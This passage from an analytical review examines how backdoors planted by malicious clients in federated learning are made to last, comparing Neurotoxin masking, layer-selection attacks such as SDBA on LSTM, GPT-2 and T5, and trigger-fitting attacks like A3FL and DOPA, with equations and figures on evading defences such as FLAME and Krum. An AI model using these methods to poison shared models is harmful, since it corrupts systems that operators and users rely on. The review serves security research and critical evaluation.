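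After 80 poisoned rounds, the three-word backdoor lasted 78 rounds unmasked and 123 masked. The two-word version lasted 54 and 93 rounds, and the one-word version 32 and 122. Shortening the trigger from three words to one cut the unmasked lifespan by more than half but barely changed the masked one. The paper's claim that earlier attacks could not insert one-word triggers at all is too strong, since its own unmasked one-word backdoor lasted 32 rounds, though that is less than half the time the attacker took to plant it.

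### Fewer appearances and larger rounds

When the attacker took part in every second round of an 80-round window, the skin-colour backdoor lasted 11 rounds without masking and 51 with it. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with the 17 and 70 rounds it lasted after 40 consecutive poisoned rounds, so the attacker apparently submitted the same number of updates in both cases. The gaps between poisoned rounds let honest clients erode the backdoor while the attacker was still building it. They shortened the unmasked backdoor's lifespan by 35% and the masked one's by 27%, as one would expect if the masked backdoor erodes more slowly.

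Kaur and colleagues found that gaps in poisoning had the opposite effect in their video models. When their attacker used the smallest share of coordinates, the backdoor from continuous poisoning settled below 25% accuracy after 53 rounds, and the one from intermittent poisoning lasted at least four times as long. But the intermittent backdoor was weaker, with an average peak accuracy of 57%, so it would have looked much less durable under Zhang and colleagues' 50% threshold.

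Masking also helped in larger rounds. With 100 clients per round, the attacker's weight in the average fell from a tenth to a hundredth, so the attacker poisoned 150 rounds. The skin-colour backdoor lasted 56 rounds without masking and 154 with it, slightly longer than the attack. The attacker poisoned only 150 of the 300,000 updates the server received over the whole run, or one in 2,000.

All these attackers submitted at least 40 poisoned updates. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Neurotoxin with far fewer. Their attacker controls one client, which the server selects about five times in a 50-round attack window. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a large image network, Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy stayed below 2% with or without a server defence, so there was no backdoor to preserve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that masking may not help when the baseline attack cannot plant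 the backdoor even briefly.

### Where masking made little difference

Masking gave no significant advantage on the 120-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues found this model easier to backdoor than the models in their other tasks. After 40 poisoned rounds, its unmasked backdoor kept much higher accuracy than the LSTM's, so masking could improve it only slightly.

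They conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models, but the two models differ in more than size. GPT-2 is a transformer, a different type of network from the LSTM. The attack on GPT-2 began in round 0, when the model already predicted 28.7% of words correctly, so it had presumably learned from other text beforehand. The attack on the LSTM began in round 2,000, when its accuracy was 16.7%. Later research outside federated learning gives mixed evidence on the effect of model size. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple attack reliably planted a backdoor only in the smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters. Backdoors from another method, BadEdit, persisted better in larger models but worked only about half the time.

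Masking also added little on the IMDB film reviews, where the attacker used harmless sentences about films to make the model call a review negative. Zhang and colleagues' only explanation is that the dataset is very easy to backdoor. They report that masking doubled the backdoor's lifespan on the tweets, but their table shows an increase of only 50%.

On CIFAR-100, masking extended the base-case backdoor's lifespan from 943 rounds to 1,723. The gain of 780 rounds was the largest in any measured case, though it was proportionally smaller than the gain on CIFAR-10, where the reported lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 279. Without masking, the backdoor lasted eight times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how little relevant data each honest client holds. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so an even split among 1,000 clients would give each client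 50. That is about five images per class in CIFAR-10, but only one for every two classes in CIFAR-100.

In the CIFAR tasks, the backdoor makes the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Masking doubled the backdoor's lifespan on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor faded too slowly for Zhang and colleagues to measure its lifespan, because honest clients had almost no relevant data.

The two EMNIST tasks show more clearly that the honest clients' data affects how much masking helps. In both, the attacker labels sevens from a Swedish collection of handwritten digits as ones. When the honest clients' data contained only digits, masking helped dramatically. The masked backdoor never fell below the threshold in Zhang and colleagues' published graph, which covers 2,000 rounds from the start of a 200-round attack, so it lasted at least about 1,800 rounds after the attack ended. When the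 data also included letters, masking helped only marginally. Digits then made up a smaller part of what honest clients trained on, so the clients' updates did less to correct the mislabelled sevens, with or without a mask.

In most of these weak cases, honest clients barely disturb the backdoor even without masking, so the mask has little erosion to prevent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar dependence on the trigger in 2018. Their word-prediction backdoors faded sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, probably because honest clients' posts contained it too, and lasted longer when an unusual opening was followed by a common final word. Low interference from honest clients is a less certain explanation for IMDB, whose trigger sentences consist of words that honest reviews are likely to contain, and for GPT-2, where the model itself may have mattered more than the clients'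 data.

On CIFAR-100, the unmasked attack left a backdoor that worked for more than 900 rounds, so a small gain from masking should not reassure whoever runs the system.

### Main accuracy

The attacks had little effect on the LSTM's main accuracy, which never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points during an attack. The changes were larger on other tasks, and the table gives main accuracy in per cent for some of these. Where two figures appear, the first is for the unmasked attack. The last column gives main accuracy when the backdoor had fallen below its threshold.

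| Task | Before the attack | End of the attack | Backdoor faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, LSTM (nationality, 100 rounds) | 16.7 | 16.5 / 16.3 | 16.5 / 16.5 |
| Tweets (second trigger) | 62.9 | 59.6 / 59.2 | 70.3 / 73.5 |
| Film reviews (second trigger) | 77.8 | 74.0 / 75.4 | 80.8 / 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10, base case | 67.5 | 65.2 / 62.3 | 76.9 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, base case | 39.9 | 47.5 / 49.9 | 53.1 / 54.1 |

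The largest fall was 5.2 points, for the masked attack on CIFAR-10. All the larger falls in the table were temporary, and accuracy later rose well above its starting level. But these models were still learning when the attack began, so the figures combine the attack's harm with the gains from ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, main accuracy rose during the attack. The tables don't include an attack-free model at the same round, which would show how much the attack lowered accuracy.

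Comparing the masked attack with the unmasked one avoids much of this problem, and it shows that masking did not consistently lower main accuracy. At the end of the CIFAR-10 attacks, main accuracy was 2.8 points lower with masking in the base case and 3.6 points lower in the edge case. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.4 and 3.4 points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that masked and unmasked attacks have the same minor effect on main accuracy. This fairly describes the Reddit results but understates the temporary fall on CIFAR-10.

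A masked attack can do more damage when the attacker has more influence. In the four-client video system of Kaur and colleagues, continuous poisoning reduced main-task accuracy by an average of 7.5% under FedAvg, and by more when the attacker used a larger share of the coordinates. Intermittent poisoning reduced it by 1.7%, less than the system's normal fluctuation of 2–3%.

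## What changes when the attacker also chooses which layers to poison?

Neurotoxin ranks all of a model's coordinates together, regardless of layer. An attacker can also choose by layer, poisoning only a few whole layers. Researchers first used this to make malicious updates harder to spot. *SDBA* then combined it with coordinate masking to make backdoors in language models last longer, but on GPT-2 the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker chose layers without masking coordinates.

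### Finding the layers that carry a backdoor

Some layers matter far more to a backdoor than others. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) find the critical ones by swapping layers between a clean model and a backdoored one. A malicious client can do this with its own data. It trains the shared model on ordinary examples until the model converges, then trains a copy of that clean model on poisoned examples, so the two differ only in what the poisoned training changed.

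The client then puts one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model and records how far backdoor accuracy falls:

$$\Delta_l = A(\text{backdoored model}) - A(\text{backdoored model with clean layer } l)$$

Here $A$ is backdoor accuracy, and the layers with the largest drops in it rank highest. The client then copies backdoored layers into the clean model, in order of rank, until the mixed model reaches a set fraction of the original backdoor accuracy, normally 95%. The copied layers are the backdoor-critical ones.

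In an invented example, a four-layer model has a backdoor accuracy of 98%. Replacing only layer 1 with its clean version lowers the accuracy to 97%. Replacing only layer 2 lowers it to 90%, only layer 3 to 15%, and only layer 4 to 60%. Layer 3 causes the largest drop, so it ranks first, followed by layer 4. Copying the backdoored layer 3 into the clean model gives 70%, which is below the 93.1% target. Adding layer 4 raises it to 95%, so the search stops with those two layers.

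The second direction is needed because a backdoor can depend on a layer that cannot produce it alone. The ranking can still mislead when either of two layers could sustain the backdoor without the other, because replacing only one would barely lower backdoor accuracy, and both would rank low.

### How few layers are enough

In a five-layer image network, a single layer carried the backdoor. Replacing any other layer left the backdoor intact, and copying this one into the clean model was enough to make the backdoor work. But this layer holds more than 98% of the network's weights, judging by the layer sizes Zhuang and colleagues list, so the result is weak evidence on whether a backdoor fits into a small part of a model.

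Better evidence comes from two larger image networks, VGG19 and ResNet18, in which Zhuang and colleagues also found that a small subset of layers was critical. They expect these to be mostly deep layers, since early layers detect edges and textures while deeper ones combine them into objects. As a control, they had the attacker poison the same number of non-critical layers, chosen at random. The server used FLAME, a defence that discards updates that differ from the majority, then clips the rest and adds noise. On VGG19, backdoor accuracy was 84% with the critical layers poisoned and 3% with the random ones. On ResNet18, it was 90% and 46%.

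FLAME accepted nearly all the updates in both versions of the attack, so the difference came from which layers the attacker poisoned. The ResNet18 result also shows that layers outside the critical set can hold a fairly strong backdoor. The control matched the number of layers but not their size. Deep layers in these networks have many more weights than early ones, so the critical layers may have done better partly because they gave the attacker more weights to change.

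Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that another study using a similar substitution method did not find that networks memorise noisy training examples in particular layers. They suggest that tying one trigger to one label takes fewer changes than memorising a set of difficult examples. If so, a backdoor with many triggers might spread over more layers than their backdoor, which used a single pixel patch.

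### Layer choice as a disguise

Zhuang and colleagues wanted to hide the attack from defences that compare clients' updates. Their attacker takes the critical layers from its backdoored model and fills the other layers with the average of clean models trained by the malicious clients, so most of the update resembles one from an honest client. On ResNet18, the FLAME defence accepted 93% of these updates, compared with under 6% when the attacker poisoned the whole model.

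Concentrating the poison can also strengthen the backdoor. With plain averaging and no defence, average backdoor accuracy on ResNet18 rose from 71% to 89%. On the five-layer network it fell from almost 100% to 79%, but there the attacker mixed its critical layer equally with the clean average to make it stand out less.

These figures show how well the backdoor worked while the attacker kept renewing it, not how long it lasted afterward, because one malicious client took part in each of the 200 training rounds. In one result that does bear on durability, backdoor accuracy on ResNet18 was only 38% when the attacker identified the critical layers just once, in the first round. It averaged 95% in the same kind of experiment when the attacker searched for them again every round. The layers that best carry a backdoor early in training are evidently not always the best ones later.

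In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) use the same search but add a repair step. A layer trained inside the backdoored model relies on signals from the other backdoored layers. Moving it into a clean model disrupts those signals, which can reduce both main and backdoor accuracy. The attacker therefore freezes the clean layers and trains the transplanted ones a little longer on poisoned data. They call this the Layer Smoothing Attack.

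On ResNet18 without a defence, smoothing raised backdoor accuracy from 85% to 97%. Under FLAME, the server accepted 90% of the smoothed updates and 57% of those from the earlier layer attack. That comparison is doubtful because Zhuang and colleagues had reported 93% acceptance for the earlier attack on the same network, with the same defence and similarly uneven data. By their figure, smoothing did not increase acceptance on ResNet18.

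Foroughi and colleagues also found that searching for critical layers less often made no significant difference, because the layers generally stayed the same. This seems inconsistent with the drop to 38%, although searching every few rounds restricts the attacker less than searching only once at the start. They describe their backdoors as persistent but report no test of what happens after the attacker leaves.

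More recent layer-level attacks also emphasise evading defences. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-Wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang et al., 2025) constrains each layer separately and reports getting past eight defences. *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) trains selected layers and clips them so that the malicious model is no longer unusually far from the honest ones.

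### How SDBA combines the two masks

*SDBA* (stealthy and long-lasting durable backdoor attack) combines the layer selection of Zhuang and colleagues with the coordinate masking of Neurotoxin, and targets models that process text. Choe, Park and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2024, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* published the accepted version online in July 2025.

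The attacker selects the layers in advance. At each step of local training, the malicious client computes the gradient on its poisoned data and sets every entry outside those layers to zero. This is layer-wise masking. Inside the selected layers, it then also sets the largest $k\%$ of entries to zero:

$$\tilde g_j = \begin{cases} g_j & \text{if } j \text{ is in a selected layer and } |g_j| < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

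Here $g_j$ is the gradient entry for coordinate $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off separating the largest $k\%$ from the rest. The published equation leaves out the absolute value, but the surrounding text makes clear that the cut-off applies to magnitude. If the server clips updates, the client also rescales its changes to the permitted length.

Neurotoxin ranks coordinates by the last aggregated update, which mostly reflects what honest clients changed. SDBA's equations instead use $g$, the attacker's own gradient. SDBA's mask removes the largest entries of the poisoned gradient, so no other mask covering the same number of coordinates would remove more of it. The mask protects the backdoor only where the attacker's gradient and the honest clients' gradients are large in the same places.

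In the earlier ten-coordinate example, both rules would mask coordinates 1 and 4, since both lists had their largest values there. If the poisoned gradient had instead been largest in coordinate 5, which honest clients had barely moved, Neurotoxin would have left that coordinate unmasked. SDBA's rule would have masked it, even though it was the attacker's most useful and probably safest choice. In practice, the two rules may mask many of the same coordinates, because the malicious client trains on both poisoned and ordinary examples, and the ordinary ones make its gradient more like the honest clients'.

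The paper's prose does not quite match its equations. Choe and colleagues describe avoiding coordinates that are large for benign clients, as Neurotoxin does, but elsewhere they write that $k\%$ of the gradients come from the attacker's benign data and only the rest are poisoned. The difference matters because a mask based on the attacker's clean examples would predict honest training better than one based on its poisoned gradient.

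### The layers that worked in each model

Choe and colleagues chose which layers to poison by testing one kind at a time, tracking how backdoor accuracy rose and fell, and then trying different masking ratios in the most promising kinds. As in the Neurotoxin experiments, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious.

The LSTM used for next-word prediction in the Neurotoxin experiments has four kinds of layer: an embedding layer, an input-to-hidden layer that processes the current word, a hidden-to-hidden layer that processes the network's running summary of the earlier words, and an output layer that predicts the next word. In attacks of 50 rounds, the backdoor was easiest to implant through the input-to-hidden layer, but it faded quickly once the attack stopped. Poisoning the hidden-to-hidden layer alone implanted almost no backdoor. Poisoning both layers made the backdoor moderately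 more durable.

The layer where a backdoor is easiest to insert may not be the layer where it lasts longest. Layer substitution cannot detect this difference because it tests the model only before honest clients update it. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last has to simulate the honest rounds that follow, as Choe and colleagues in effect did.

The final LSTM attack masked 80% of the coordinates in the input-to-hidden layer and none in the hidden-to-hidden layer. The paper's explanation is that honest training often changes the input-to-hidden layer, so the backdoor has to avoid the coordinates that change most, while the hidden-to-hidden layer holds the context of the whole sentence and needs the full backdoor.

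The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with a mask based on the attacker's own gradient. If the layer's gradient entries followed a bell curve, the smallest 20% in magnitude would hold only about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length. The attacker would be poisoning the layer very weakly, even though the backdoor barely works unless that layer is poisoned. A mask based on clean data would leave more of the poisoned gradient in place, unless the clean and poisoned gradients were large in exactly the same coordinates.

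The paper is also inconsistent about this layer. Its graph of masked shares supports the choice of 80%, but its discussion says that masking less improved the layer's performance. If the discussion were right, coordinate masking would contribute little to the LSTM backdoor, and most of the gain would come from the choice of layers.

Even the version with 80% masking differs sharply from Neurotoxin, which did worse than an unmasked attack on the Reddit LSTM whenever it masked 35% or more of the whole model. SDBA leaves the embedding layer untouched, and embeddings made up about 94% of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. If the proportions here are similar, SDBA masks well over 90% of the model and still plants a durable backdoor. The location of the coordinates the attacker can change therefore matters more than their number.

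GPT-2 is a series of blocks, each with an attention part, which combines information from different words, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately. Each part has two main weight layers. Attacks of 30 rounds could implant a backdoor through any of these four kinds of layer, but poisoning the MLP's first linear layer worked best. Poisoning that layer in every block also worked better than spreading the backdoor over several kinds of layer. Choe and colleagues then masked different shares of that layer's coordinates, and the backdoor lasted longest when they masked none.

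A separate comparison of layers and masking ratios on GPT-2 reached the same conclusion. It found that a masking ratio of 1.0 worked best, which presumably means that the attacker used all the coordinates in the layer. If the ratio were the share of coordinates masked out, the attacker would have had nothing to poison.

The attack needed a different configuration for T5, which has an encoder that processes a text and a decoder that generates an answer from it. The critical layers were the embeddings, the MLP layers in both the encoder and decoder, and the decoder's self-attention layers. The best attack poisoned only the decoder's MLP layers, with 10% of their coordinates masked. On the question-answering dataset WebQuestions, its backdoor was more accurate and lasted longer than Neurotoxin's.

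The best masked share was 80% in one layer of the LSTM and zero in the other, zero in GPT-2, and 10% in T5, so no single value was best for all three models.

### Why the MLP layers?

Choe and colleagues explain the transformer results with the idea, which they take from earlier research by Geva and colleagues, that an MLP works like a memory with keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input $x$ is

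$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a list of weights in the first layer, $v_i$ is a list in the second, and $\sigma$ is a function that passes large positive scores and suppresses most others. Each key $k_i$ responds to a pattern in the text. When the pattern is present, the matching value $v_i$ is added to the output. By poisoning only the first layer, the attacker changes which patterns set off which values. It can make the trigger phrase call up something that the model already knows how to produce, such as an insult.

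This account could also explain why the backdoor lasts. If ordinary text gives a key a strongly negative score, where $\sigma$ is nearly flat, honest training produces almost no gradient for that key. A key that responds only to the trigger would then stay as the attacker left it. But the GPT-2 trigger consists of common words about skin colour, which also occur in honest clients' posts, so honest training may still change the keys that respond to it.

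Choe and colleagues did not test any of this. They could have checked whether the trigger activates a few keys that ordinary posts leave inactive, or whether restoring those keys removes the backdoor. They found that poisoning the keys worked better than poisoning the values, which fits the account but would fit other explanations too. They also suggest that honest clients are unlikely to overwrite the backdoor because GPT-2 has so many parameters. But the number of parameters would help every attack on GPT-2, including the baseline, so it cannot explain why poisoning one layer works better than poisoning another.

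### How long the backdoors lasted

Choe and colleagues used Reddit posts to compare SDBA with Neurotoxin and the baseline attack. The table gives each attack's lifespan, in rounds, when the server used no defence.

| Model | Poisoned rounds | Threshold | Baseline | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 3% | 36 | 118 | 166 |
| GPT-2 | 30 | 50% | 355 | 391 | 565 |

The two rows cannot be compared because, with a threshold of 3%, an LSTM backdoor counts as alive until it has practically disappeared, the two models had different triggers, and the paper is inconsistent about whether lifespans start at the beginning or the end of the attack. Within each row, SDBA's backdoor lasted more than 40% longer than Neurotoxin's. It also outlasted Neurotoxin's in nearly all the tests with server defences.

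Neurotoxin more than tripled the baseline's lifespan on the LSTM but added only 10% on GPT-2, where Zhang and colleagues had also seen little benefit. They attributed this to the unmasked backdoor leaving little for a mask to improve. SDBA's result counts against that explanation, because its backdoor lasted 210 rounds longer than the baseline's on GPT-2.

The attacks barely affected main accuracy while they were under way. When the attack on GPT-2 ended, main accuracy was 23.3% both with SDBA and without any attack. By the time SDBA's backdoor accuracy fell below 50%, main accuracy had dropped to 20.0%. It also dropped after the baseline and Neurotoxin attacks, to 21.5% and 21.3%. SDBA's figure comes from a later round, and the paper gives no attack-free accuracy for that round, so the backdoor may not have caused the extra loss.

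In the sentiment tasks, which used the LSTM, SDBA's backdoor clearly lasted longest on film reviews, but none of the attacks had much effect on tweets.

### Does the layer or the coordinate do the work?

On GPT-2, SDBA's advantage over the baseline comes from its choice of layer. It masked no coordinates inside the MLP layer, so the advantage cannot come from avoiding the coordinates that other clients update most. Neurotoxin did avoid those coordinates, across the whole model, and its backdoor lasted only 36 rounds longer than the baseline's.

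Honest clients might still change that MLP layer less than the rest of the model. The backdoor would then last for the reason Zhang and colleagues originally proposed, although the attacker would have found the parameters that change little by testing layers instead of by looking at past updates. Choe and colleagues selected the layer because backdoors did well in it, and they did not report how much honest training changed each layer. Poisoning a single layer might instead produce a stronger backdoor to begin with, which would take longer to erode at the same rate.

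Layer size explains at most part of the pattern. In GPT-2's standard design, the two MLP layers are equally large, and each has four times as many weights as the second attention layer. That attention layer gave the worst results of the four, as one would expect if the attacker needs many weights to work with. But size cannot explain why the first MLP layer gave better results than the second.

It is clearer that SDBA leads than by how much. Choe and colleagues chose the best layer and masked share after trying several on the same model and data, with the same 30-round attack, so some of that setting's advantage may be luck. The GPT-2 runs also started with different main accuracies, at 19.3% for the baseline, 20.3% for Neurotoxin and 21.4% for SDBA. Backdoors tend to last longer in models that have trained further, so this may have favoured SDBA, although the three models were within 0.1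 points of one another when the attack ended.

On the LSTM, SDBA changed both the layers and the coordinates, so its 48-round lead over Neurotoxin could come from either. The choice of layers accounts for some of the gain, because adding the hidden-to-hidden layer helped before any coordinate masking. How much the 80% mask added is unclear because the graph and the discussion disagree. Neurotoxin has a large advantage over the baseline without choosing layers, which shows that coordinate masking can work on this model. It is therefore more plausible here than on GPT-2 that both contribute.

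## How does masking compare with other ways of making a backdoor last?

Coordinate masking and layer selection both control where in the model the attacker stores a backdoor. Other attacks can change any weight and instead alter things such as the inputs that set off the backdoor or the features that the model connects with the trigger. Several of these attacks outlasted Neurotoxin by a wide margin in the papers that introduced them. But the longest-lasting ones fit the trigger to weaknesses that the model may already have, so some of the lasting effect may not come from anything the attacker planted.

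### Rare inputs and divided triggers

The edge-case backdoor of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues targets only unusual inputs, which honest clients rarely train on, so their training is less likely to overwrite it. A masked attack can also target common inputs, because it limits the attacker's update to coordinates that honest training changes little.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, divides an artificial trigger among several malicious clients. If the trigger is a square patch, each client trains on images that contain only one piece of it, and the attacker adds the whole patch when the model is in use. Dividing the trigger makes each update less conspicuous. It might also make the backdoor last longer, because the model links each piece to the same label, and honest training would have to weaken enough of those links to disable the whole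 patch. The full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), from *Beyond Traditional Threats*, also trains clients on combinations of the pieces, which adds more overlap. Both attacks need several malicious clients, whereas Neurotoxin can work with one.

*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which dividing the trigger did not make DBA durable. Five of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server used Robust Learning Rate, a defence that reverses the update to any coordinate on which clients disagree about the direction. The backdoor accuracy of both DBA and Neurotoxin fell below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds.

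### Making honest training maintain the backdoor

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) first examined which honest data erases a backdoor. In a single round, they made a CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds. They then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when honest clients had no other cars, and faded sooner when they had no birds. Removing other kinds of image made little difference.

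Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suspected that backdoors fade faster when honest clients hold similar images, and this experiment tests that idea directly. The test is drastic, though, because if honest clients have no car images, the model may gradually forget what cars look like, and nothing in its training corrects it for labeling some of them as birds. The experiment therefore shows which data makes the backdoor fade, but not how much a realistic change in that data would matter.

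The birds help because honest clients keep teaching the model to recognise them. If the model represents a triggered car much as it represents a bird, the same training helps to maintain the backdoor. Chameleon strengthens this effect by training the model in two stages. An image classifier contains an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final layer that assigns a label to the embedding. The malicious client first trains the encoder with a contrastive loss, which for image $i$ has the basic form

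$$-\frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{s \in S(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_s/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, scaled to length 1, $S(i)$ is the set of images with the same label, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the embeddings. Lowering the loss moves the embeddings of images with the same label together and the rest apart. Since the poisoned cars carry the label "bird", their embeddings move towards the birds and away from the other cars. Chameleon gives extra weight to images with the attacker's label. The client then freezes the encoder and trains only the final layer.

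Neurotoxin tries to put the backdoor where honest training won't disturb it, while Chameleon tries to make honest training reinforce it. With 230 poisoned rounds, Chameleon's striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of the three attacks Dai and Li tested against it. A backdoor on cars with racing stripes lasted 264 rounds, compared with 70 for the best competing attack. Dai and Li attribute the shorter lifespan to the racing stripes' varied colours and positions, which make it harder for the model to represent all the triggered cars alike.

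### Fitting the trigger to the model

An arbitrary pixel patch usually has little effect on a model's output until the attacker trains the model to respond to it. An attacker who can add a trigger to the input can instead look for a pattern that already pushes the model towards the chosen label.

A small invented example shows why such a trigger might last. Suppose a model calls an image a bird whenever

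$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 1$$

is positive, and honest training has produced $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0$. A car with $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ has a score of −1, so the model does not call it a bird. If the trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, the attacker has to raise $w_2$ above 1, and the backdoor disappears when honest training lowers it again. If the trigger instead adds 1 to $x_1$, the score is already 2. Honest clients could disable this trigger only by changing a weight that they use to recognise birds.

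A3FL looks for a trigger that would survive an attempt to remove it. The attacker cannot predict future models exactly, because it sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's defence. It therefore makes a copy of the shared model and trains the copy to label triggered images correctly, which simulates a server that knows the trigger and tries to unlearn it. It then chooses a trigger $\delta$ that works on both models:

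$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \big[L(\delta; w_t) + \lambda L(\delta; w'_t)\big]$$

$L$ is the loss for giving triggered images the attacker's label, $w_t$ is the shared model, $w'_t$ is the copy, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the copy. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and training the copy to resist it. The attacker then poisons its data with the finished trigger and trains its submission in the usual way.

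In the CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang, Jia and colleagues allowed attacks only between rounds 1,900 and 2,000. With one malicious client and norm clipping, A3FL reached a backdoor accuracy of 99.75%, while none of the other four attacks exceeded 13.9%. With five malicious clients, A3FL's backdoor accuracy was still above 80% when training ended 1,000 rounds after the attack.

The simulated unlearning accounted for only part of this durability. In a version of the experiment with 20 malicious clients and no defence, A3FL's backdoor accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 85% with the simulated unlearning and 69% without it, still long-lived by the usual 50% threshold. A trigger fitted only to the current model can evidently last when the attacker controls many clients, but the ablation does not show whether it would last with five.

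DOPA, the attack of Qin and colleagues, fits one trigger to several simulated clients. The attacker makes copies of the shared model, three by default, and trains each on a different part of its own data with a different learning rate. For each copy $k$, it computes the gradient $g_k$ that would improve the trigger, and then measures how well the $K$ gradients agree:

$$C = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_j)\big)$$

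The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and zero or negative when they do not agree. For three copies with pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, $C$ is about 0.43. The attacker takes larger steps when $C$ is high, assuming that a change that works for all the copies will also work for future models. Another rule keeps the trigger's brightness and variation close to those of random pixels. Without this rule, the backdoor collapsed after about 300 rounds when the server added noise to the updates.

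In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose EDBA, which looks for a trigger that makes the model's output as different as possible from its output for the clean image. It updates the trigger as the model changes. The attacker then trains the model to give triggered images a chosen label. Wang and colleagues argue that honest updates interfere less with a backdoor that is clearly separate from the main task.

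*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach, training the model to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as ordinary images of the target class. As with Chameleon, honest training on that class should then maintain the backdoor. SPA uses a frozen copy of the shared model as a reference to keep the features of clean images from changing much. It also optimises the trigger so that the trigger already pushes the shared model towards the target label.

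The optimised trigger seems to matter more than feature matching. When SPA matched features but used a fixed trigger, its backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68%, about the same as the baseline attack's 67%. An optimised trigger raised it to 94%, and a constraint on how the trigger affects features raised it to 99.9%. These figures measure the backdoor's accuracy, not how long it lasts, but they suggest that SPA and A3FL work for similar reasons. EDBA and SPA give contradictory explanations for durability, and both could be largely incidental if durability comes mainly from a well-fitted trigger.

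### A lasting backdoor or an existing weakness?

A fitted trigger may work even on a model that no attacker has poisoned. Qin and colleagues noticed this when the server used Krum, a defence that applies only the update closest to the others. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, yet DOPA's trigger still worked on 40–50% of images. They then took a trigger from a DOPA run and tried it on a separate model trained only by honest clients, where it worked on 50.38% of images.

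By the usual 50% threshold, that clean model would count as backdoored. In a lifespan test, a backdoor with the same trigger could appear to survive indefinitely even if honest training had erased all the attacker's changes. The effect depends on the task, since DOPA's triggers did not transfer this way on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset. It also doesn't explain all of DOPA's success on CIFAR-10, where backdoor accuracy was close to 100% under many defences.

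This makes lifespans hard to compare with Neurotoxin's. For a fixed patch or an ordinary phrase, high backdoor accuracy usually means that part of the attacker's change remains in the weights. A fitted trigger might work even on a model that was never attacked, so the experimenter also needs to test the final trigger on such a model after the same number of training rounds. The main lifespan comparisons for A3FL, SPA and EDBA are between attacks and don't include this control. Zhu and colleagues describe the pattern that SPA looks for as a "natural backdoor" and an inherent vulnerability of the shared model.

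To use the trigger, the attacker must be able to alter the input each time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear otherwise. Neurotoxin and Chameleon do not require this access, because both also work with natural triggers.

### Forecasting honest updates

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen et al., 2022) describes an attacker that anticipates the honest updates that will follow its own and trains the backdoor to survive them. Neurotoxin makes a much simpler forecast from the last round and uses a mask to fix in advance which coordinates the attacker can change. Wen and colleagues' attacker can change any coordinate, as long as the backdoor still works after the expected updates.

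The forecasting attack depends on how well the attacker can anticipate other clients' training. Dai and Li compared it with Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100 at three levels of data unevenness. With the most even split, the forecasting attack's backdoor lasted 229 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 112. Neurotoxin's lasted longer on the other two, with 230 rounds against 193 on the middle split and 214 against 137 on the most uneven. This is probably because the attacker's own data became a poorer guide to everyone else's. Neurotoxin doesn't need such a guide because it uses the real combined update. The forecasting attack also failed to plant its backdoor when the server combined norm clipping with either Krum or FLAME, the filtering defence from the earlier layer-poisoning tests.

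### Hybrids of masking and trigger design

Some attacks combine a fitted trigger with a rule for choosing which parameters to poison. IBA (NeurIPS 2023) learns its trigger and poisons parameters that honest clients rarely update. PerDoor (2022) combines a specially constructed trigger with a search for stable parameters. In both, the trigger should make the backdoor easier to learn, and the choice of parameters should protect it from later updates.

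Comparing IBA with Neurotoxin does not show how much parameter selection helps, because the two attacks also use different triggers. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, IBA succeeded more often than Neurotoxin. *BackDFL* attributes the difference to IBA's optimised trigger, but did not measure how long the backdoors lasted.

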